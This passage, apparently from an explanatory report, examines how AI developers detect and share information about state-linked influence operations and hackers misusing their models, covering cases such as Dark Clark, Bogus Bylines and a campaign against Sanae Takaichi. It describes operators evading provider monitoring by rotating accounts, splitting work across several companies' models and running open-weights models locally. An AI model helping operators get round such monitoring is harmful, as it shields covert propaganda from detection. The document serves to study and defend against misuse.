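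The company that made the video tool would have found it harder to spot the operation alone. Its staff could have seen short descriptions of scenes, but not the Russian source text, the French translation or the request for hashtags. OpenAI had all of these, and had also seen the same operators write advertisements for unlicensed online gambling, which is part of why it thinks a marketing company was responsible. OpenAI's information was also incomplete. A caption in one TikTok video contained a grammatical error that was not in ChatGPT's French, so somebody had probably transcribed it from the audio without knowing French well.

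The videos did better than the operation's written posts, but not by enough to make the operation influential. The TikTok channel's 56 videos averaged 105 likes, and one reached 63,300 views, while the main X account had 172 followers. OpenAI lowered the whole operation from Category 3 to Category 2 on the Breakout Scale after the French government agency VIGINUM and open-source researchers found that its partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their material without the site owners' knowledge.

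Anthropic faced the same gap in Bangladesh, where one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news favouring the Awami League, then out of power. The person's software requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time, and obtained at least 1,500 image prompts in all. Claude could not generate images, so Anthropic concluded that the prompts were probably used with other companies' models. It shared indicators with the distribution platforms and "other partners" but did not say whether any of them made image generators. On a smaller scale, the user behind the Africa-focused operation No Bell asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini.

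Hackers divide their work too. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that the users of a group of Chinese-language accounts, which it called "Phish and Scripts", had written phishing emails and debugged malware with ChatGPT. The security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already reported on hackers whose activity overlapped with theirs and whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. At least one email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

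These users asked ChatGPT how they could automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model. They seemed to want a system that would read web pages, compile a list of people to email and generate content likely to interest each person. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared indicators with industry partners, but could not tell whether the users ever built the system or which model they chose. DeepSeek would have had records if they used its online service, but if they downloaded the model, there may have been no records outside the group.

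### "Cyber special operations" and models without a provider

DeepSeek and some other developers release open-weights models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. An operator who runs a downloaded model on their own computers needs no account with the developer, and the prompts and answers stay there. The developer therefore has no email address, IP address or payment record to share. It cannot ban the operator, and it would have nothing to search if another company sent it a tip.

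OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. Takaichi had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments about her, complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents, and posts accusing her of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused to help, and the user paused.

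At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. The report covered five of the plan's six themes, leaving out only the positive comments about Inner Mongolia. The refusal had kept OpenAI's model out of the planning, but the campaign had apparently gone ahead without it.

This was one of several status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", meaning covert work against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. The reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on the teams' own machines for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. One monthly report mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and with Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI could not confirm any of this, and people who write progress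 reports for their superiors have reasons to exaggerate.

OpenAI could, however, check what the teams had supposedly done in public. The report on the Takaichi campaign listed its hashtags, including a rare Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for the phrase and found small numbers of posts from late October on X, the Japanese art-sharing site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. The memes posted with it accused Takaichi of far-right connections and complained about American tariffs, both themes in the plan. Many of the accounts were created in late October. In November a more idiomatic version of the phrase appeared with the same memes, and one YouTube channel put both versions on the same video, which suggests the operators had corrected their Japanese.

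One X account also connected the campaign with older activity. Before it attacked Takaichi in November, it had posted only nine replies, all in January, to a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, whom the user's reports named as a target. Other reports described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian and a website that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents. The investigators found an obituary on X from when, according to Voice of America, rumours of Jie's death were spreading. They had already linked the website to Spamouflage in 2024.

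None of this required the model suppliers' cooperation. Operators who generate text privately still have to publish it where platforms and open-source researchers can see it. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The posts OpenAI found had almost no audience. The most viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on the YouTube channel had more than four.

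But OpenAI knew which hashtag to look for only because the user had asked ChatGPT to polish the reports. If the user had done this with Qwen on an office computer, OpenAI would have had no prompts to investigate and so no tip to send, and sharing between AI developers can't make up for that. Social media platforms were probably the most useful recipients here, because they could have checked the user's claims about filing thousands of false complaints to get dissidents' accounts restricted. OpenAI acknowledges in its case study that only the platforms have the evidence needed to verify some of the claims, but does not mention sending them anything.

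### Formal channels between AI developers

The main formal channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies that build the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed a voluntary, members-only agreement to share information with one another.

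Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
- **Threats**, which the agreement defines as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them. Members may share indicators and information about who is responsible.
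- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The agreement is deliberately narrow, and its stated purpose is to manage serious risks to national security and public safety. Its three categories do not include influence operations, and its definition of a threat mostly excludes them because it covers attacks on models. A2Z's operators used a model for ordinary writing and posted the results on social media. A banned operator who opens a new account might count as gaining unauthorised access, but the Forum does not list that as an example. The scope had not widened by mid-2026, when the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* listed the same three categories.

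While preparing the agreement, the Forum did help brief researchers at other member companies on lessons from OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which cover influence operations. But OpenAI had already published those reports, so the briefings are not evidence that members exchange private indicators about influence operations through the Forum.

Members do use the channel for other things. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks under rules meant to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It did not say how often. It also planned a trial with AI companies outside the Forum, which could matter because operators who change models can choose a company that isn't a member. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was a founder.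 In May the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, and pointed to cybersecurity as a field where sharing threat intelligence is a more mature practice.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is meant to set standards, and there is no indication that it will pass on tips about operators.

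For influence operations, AI developers still rely on direct contact and published reports. Anthropic (2025) reported in August that it had shared indicators of misuse with unnamed "third-party safety teams". In its September 2026 report, it published indicators for other companies to use. For a network of about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 X accounts, Anthropic released a sample of the web addresses and an identifier that ties the sites to a single account, and offered the full list separately. An AI developer outside the Forum can search its own users' prompts for those addresses as easily as a member can.

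## Researchers, governments and the limits of sharing

Published indicators also reach people outside technology companies, such as reporters, academics, fact-checkers and officials. These people have evidence that an AI developer lacks, and they are often the first to see an operation's effects.

### "Dark Clark"

In October 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in Latin America but could see almost none of its effects. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the operation "Dark Clark". It aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and partly to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI rated it Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, higher than any operation it had disrupted before.

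According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create the campaign's content. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they did use ChatGPT for some forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings.

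The operation took its name from "Mia Clark", the invented head of a think tank called the Social Research Center. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and its local staff apparently did real research without knowing they worked for Russians. OpenAI concluded that the operators controlled the center because their reports discussed wage scales, hiring and firing (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

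People in the region had already seen the results. In March 2026 the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it.

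The operators also claimed that in May they had written to schools in Lima from a fake education authority address. They asked the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR, the Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news site picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

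The fact-check, the denial and the politician's response are useful evidence because they are independent of the operators' own claims. OpenAI found that the operators had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the operators' reports alone would prove little. The public reactions confirm that the stories circulated, and the ChatGPT accounts connect those stories with people in Russia. This evidence does not show how many people believed the stories, since a government may deny a rumour that few of its citizens have heard.

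OpenAI published its findings seven months after Lupa Media's fact-check. If fact-checkers routinely sent AI developers transcripts of fake recordings, the developers could search for matching scripts while a campaign was still running.

### What outside researchers add

An outside researcher can follow an operation across platforms without anyone's permission. Nimmo found Spamouflage this way in 2019, without any company's records, by recognising a pattern in its posts on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube. He recalled at a June 2026 event (OpenAI, 2026) that the accounts would make one political post and then four or five about something like a Sichuan dinner or a beautiful mountain.

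Company investigators build on such work. When EUvsDisinfo asked Nimmo how OpenAI keeps propaganda networks out of its training data, he declined to give details but said that the company draws on years of research and that several organisations publicly document the networks' domains. He also cited a peer-reviewed study of four chatbots in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, which carried more weight than his own assurance would have. The study found that the chatbots only occasionally referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, and probably did so because little else was available on the subject.

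The people an operation impersonates can also contribute. The International Burke Institute, the supposed think tank behind the Russian campaign that OpenAI disrupted in August 2026, listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, by Jessica Brandt of CFR, reports that none of them had heard of the institute. Brandt also writes that Meta reviewed information from OpenAI, disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and reported that the operators had tried to plant fabricated papers on academic websites.

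Outsiders matter most when operators run open-weights models on their own computers, where AI developers can't monitor them. TechLetters' *AI propaganda factories* argues that serious operators will prefer such models because hosted services can detect and shut down their operations. If so, AI developers' reports will increasingly describe less capable operators, and outsiders will have to find the others through the content those operators publish.

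### "Bogus Bylines"

The October 2026 report also covers an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", which gave outsiders an unusual chance to check OpenAI's work. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI identified almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI placed the articles in Category 4 and the operation's social media comments, which drew little response, in Category 2. OpenAI thought the operation resembled a commercial campaign for hire but could not identify who was behind it.

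OpenAI did not name the outlets, according to Antoniuk, but journalists found some of them. NPR identified the progressive American site Daily Kos and the London-based Middle East Monitor, where NBC News had counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. NBC's count independently supports a substantial part of OpenAI's total. Knowing the outlets also gives readers some idea of what the rating means, which OpenAI's count alone does not. Anyone can post in the Daily Kos community section without staff review, so an article there is much weaker evidence that an operation has fooled an editor.

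Middle East Monitor has since taken down the author pages. Readers are now less likely to trust the invented authors, but it is harder for researchers to repeat NBC's count. Archiving the articles before the outlets heard about them would have avoided this problem.

### What governments add

Governments can search premises, intercept messages, follow money through banks and compel companies to hand over records, none of which technology companies can do outside their own services. The private details of Russia's 2016 hacking operation, for instance, came from the US Justice Department, and the FBI attributed Spamouflage to Chinese law enforcement, as Nimmo's colleague Albert Zhang recalled at the June 2026 event.

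Investigators of Dark Clark most need a government's help with attribution. According to Johnson, the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, also known as La Compania, "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. Press reports describe Politology as a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) adds that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, has reportedly taken control of that network.

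But people may ask about an organisation because they compete with it or want a job there. OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to any Russian agency. A year earlier, in an interview OpenAI published in October 2025, Nimmo had warned against assuming that a government runs every operation that serves its interests. Payroll records or intercepted messages could settle the question, and an intelligence service is much more likely to have them.

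Most of the documented information flows from OpenAI to governments. OpenAI said it had shared information on both October cases with "the relevant authorities", according to Bot Mutiny, which does not name them or report what they did with it. Nimmo also briefs officials in person. In June 2024 he visited officials in Washington with Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official who leads OpenAI's national security policy, and was surprised that they had printed out his report and highlighted and tabbed the key findings. Zakrzewski describes the visit in *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*. Two years later Nimmo joined the OpenAI event from Brussels and said that officials there and in Washington welcomed such briefings.

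He explained that they do so because, when they know what OpenAI sees, they also know what it doesn't see, namely AI-written social media content with much of an audience. That absence is reassuring only about OpenAI's models. Nimmo called OpenAI's view "our little slice of the AI world", and an official who heard only from OpenAI might mistake that slice for the whole. Nimmo did not say at the event, or in the EUvsDisinfo interview, what governments should tell companies in return.

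### The call for data

Most outsiders cannot check OpenAI's conclusions as easily as NBC could count articles, because the company publishes its judgment that certain accounts belong together, with a few examples, but keeps most of the evidence private. Josh A. Goldstein, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, raised this problem within days of OpenAI's first influence operations report. Their essay appeared in *MIT Technology Review* on 8 June 2024, as CSET noted in *Propagandists are using AI too* (2024).

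Goldstein and DiResta praised OpenAI for prominently assessing impact, because hype about foreign trolls can itself damage trust in elections. But they complained that outsiders can learn only so much from a company's own description of an operation, and that powerful platforms "shouldn't just be taken at their word". Researchers with the data could confirm or refute the company's claims.

They pointed to two precedents. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company regularly gave researchers, and sometimes the public, sets of posts from fake accounts linked to states. Meta at first shared data with outside partners before removing a network, and later switched to an archive of content from networks it had already removed.

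Each arrangement allows a different kind of check. Anyone with a public Twitter dataset could count the posts, look for languages or targets the company had overlooked, and compare the accounts with those in other operations. Meta's early partners could examine accounts while they were still live, along with real users' replies, but Meta chose the partners. An archive is safer, since nobody can warn the operators, but it comes too late to stop a mistaken removal. In all three cases the company decided which accounts to include, so researchers could find false accusations more easily than operations it had missed.

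OpenAI's first report offered summaries and selected examples. Goldstein and DiResta wanted it to expand its data-sharing relationships with researchers. Some later reports gave outsiders more to investigate, such as the rare hashtag used in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Anyone can search for a hashtag, but it leads only to an operation's public posts. A researcher would need the prompts to test whether a particular ChatGPT user was behind them.

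Prompts are harder to release than tweets because the people who wrote them never published them. They may contain a victim's messages or the names of dissidents, and OpenAI could have accused the wrong person. The company could reduce these risks by giving vetted outside researchers only the outputs it has already matched to public posts, with dates. The researchers could then test the match without seeing everything the user typed.

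At the June 2026 event, Nimmo defended the reports on different grounds. He said that when OpenAI began publishing them in early 2024, people were speculating about how operators might use AI but had no real information about how they were using it. The company's investigators also said that they look for an innocent explanation, present their evidence to colleagues and need approval before they act, and that they sometimes drop a case halfway through. These checks should reduce mistakes, but everyone who carries them out works for OpenAI. Nimmo did not say whether outside researchers should have the underlying data.

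Brandt, who once directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, asks for less than Goldstein and DiResta. She wants AI developers to publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies came to publish theirs. These reports would give journalists and academics leads and help policymakers anticipate threats. Regular reports would also make operations easier to follow over time, but readers would still have to trust the companies' account of them.

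### Incentives to play threats down, or up

Independent data is especially important because OpenAI has a stake in how people interpret its findings. Darren Linvill of Clemson University raised this issue in 2024 when he spoke about Nimmo's incentives. According to Zakrzewski's Washington Post profile, Nimmo replied that he measures impact on the Breakout Scale, which he devised before he joined OpenAI.

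This is a fair answer to the suspicion that he chose a measure to suit his employer. The two ratings of October 2026 also support him, because a company determined to minimise its problems would hardly have announced its first Category 5. However, the scale measures how far an operation has spread, and Linvill also worries about how much AI helped it spread, on which he and OpenAI still differ. OpenAI wrote that both October operations closely resembled those from before AI and used AI "to make some of the workflows easier". Linvill agreed that the Russians had used it as a shortcut. But he told NPR that it did more for the Iranians, because it helped them write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought they would have struggled much more a few years ago.

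In June 2026 critics suspected OpenAI of the opposite bias. It had exposed a Chinese campaign, "Data Center Bandwagon", that blamed data centres for Americans' rising electricity prices, while OpenAI wanted to build more of them. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese during Beijing business hours, and OpenAI linked them to a private technology company that probably worked for provincial governments. OpenAI also had a stake in the second campaign it exposed that day, "Tech and Tariffs". A connected network on X was falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, and OpenAI identified that network from behaviour that anyone could observe.

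CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story about the report, pointed out that the company "is not a neutral party" on data centres but had not claimed that foreign propaganda was driving the opposition. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* was harsher. It called OpenAI's findings a "considerable boon" to Republican lawmakers, who had asked the Trump administration earlier that month to investigate foreign campaigns against American AI, and a "convenient narrative" for developers facing local opposition. It also warned that fear of foreign interference could draw attention away from communities' real anxieties.

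Nimmo told CyberScoop that "this was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate", that many people on both sides held sincere views, and that OpenAI had seen no sign that the operation had succeeded. OpenAI rated the two campaigns in Categories 1 and 2. Zhang said that some of the posts had about three views, and guessed that these were from himself, Nimmo and the operator.

Others at OpenAI were less careful. Chris Nicholson of the company's global affairs staff, who hosted the June event, summed up by saying that Americans with legitimate opinions were "getting influenced". Nimmo replied that they could be if they saw the posts, but that this operation had had no impact. OpenAI also presented the campaign as an attack on "a foundation of US technological leadership", a strong description for posts that hardly anyone read. The evidence in the report does not support dismissing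 opponents of data centres as foreign dupes, but OpenAI's language makes it easier to use the report that way.

### Legal barriers

A company that decides to share more still needs a legal basis under European data protection law to pass on information that identifies a person, and it must pass on no more than the purpose requires. Nimmo and Hutchins addressed this by fitting the level of detail to the recipient.

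Competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another, mainly to stop them fixing prices or dividing up customers. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break that law. An agreement among AI developers to refuse the same customers would be legally riskier than a tip that leaves each company to investigate and decide for itself.

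The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to remove some of these worries. It protects companies from certain lawsuits and from federal competition law when they share "cyber threat indicators" under its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it that November, at first only until the end of January 2026.

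Even when fully in force, the Act does little for most of the cases Nimmo works on. It covers signs of hacking, such as malware and attempts to defeat security controls. The North Korean web addresses that OpenAI passed on in 2025 fit that description, but a list of invented journalists does not. Companies that share such a list have to rely on their ordinary contracts and privacy policies.

### The dispute over government contact

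The United States has also closed or cut several offices that a company might have called. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation, and in August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced cuts to the centre that Brandt had directed. OpenAI could still report in October 2026 that it had sent information to authorities. But these offices also collected intelligence from across the government, and companies now have fewer places to get it.

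Rubio justified his decision by accusing the office of censoring Americans. The underlying objection is that platforms may feel obliged to remove posts or accounts that officials point out, which lets the government suppress speech that the Constitution forbids it to ban. A company that relies on government contracts or fears regulation may not treat a tip as optional. Officials may also mistake a citizen for a foreigner, and the citizen then loses an account for holding an unpopular opinion.

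Defenders of such contact reply that officials may inform and persuade companies as long as they do not threaten them, and that a platform can't judge a foreign operation properly if the government withholds what it knows. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and several social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. The case had already affected sharing. In November 2023 Meta, where Nimmo then worked, said the federal government had stopped sending it information about foreign election interference in July, the month a judge first restricted such contact.

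Nimmo did not discuss the closures or the court case at the two OpenAI events or with EUvsDisinfo, but he did explain how he separates interference from opinion. In June 2026 he said it is "totally fine" for someone to ask ChatGPT for a tweet supporting a candidate and post it from their own account. If a person associated with Chinese law enforcement generates almost the same tweet for a fake American account, the deception makes it interference. This test protects opinions better than one based on content would, but it depends on knowing who runs the account, and sometimes only a government knows that. Companies would therefore need a way to receive such information while remaining free to reject it. For example, governments could send written tips with the evidence attached, without asking for anything to be removed, and let the companies publish them later.
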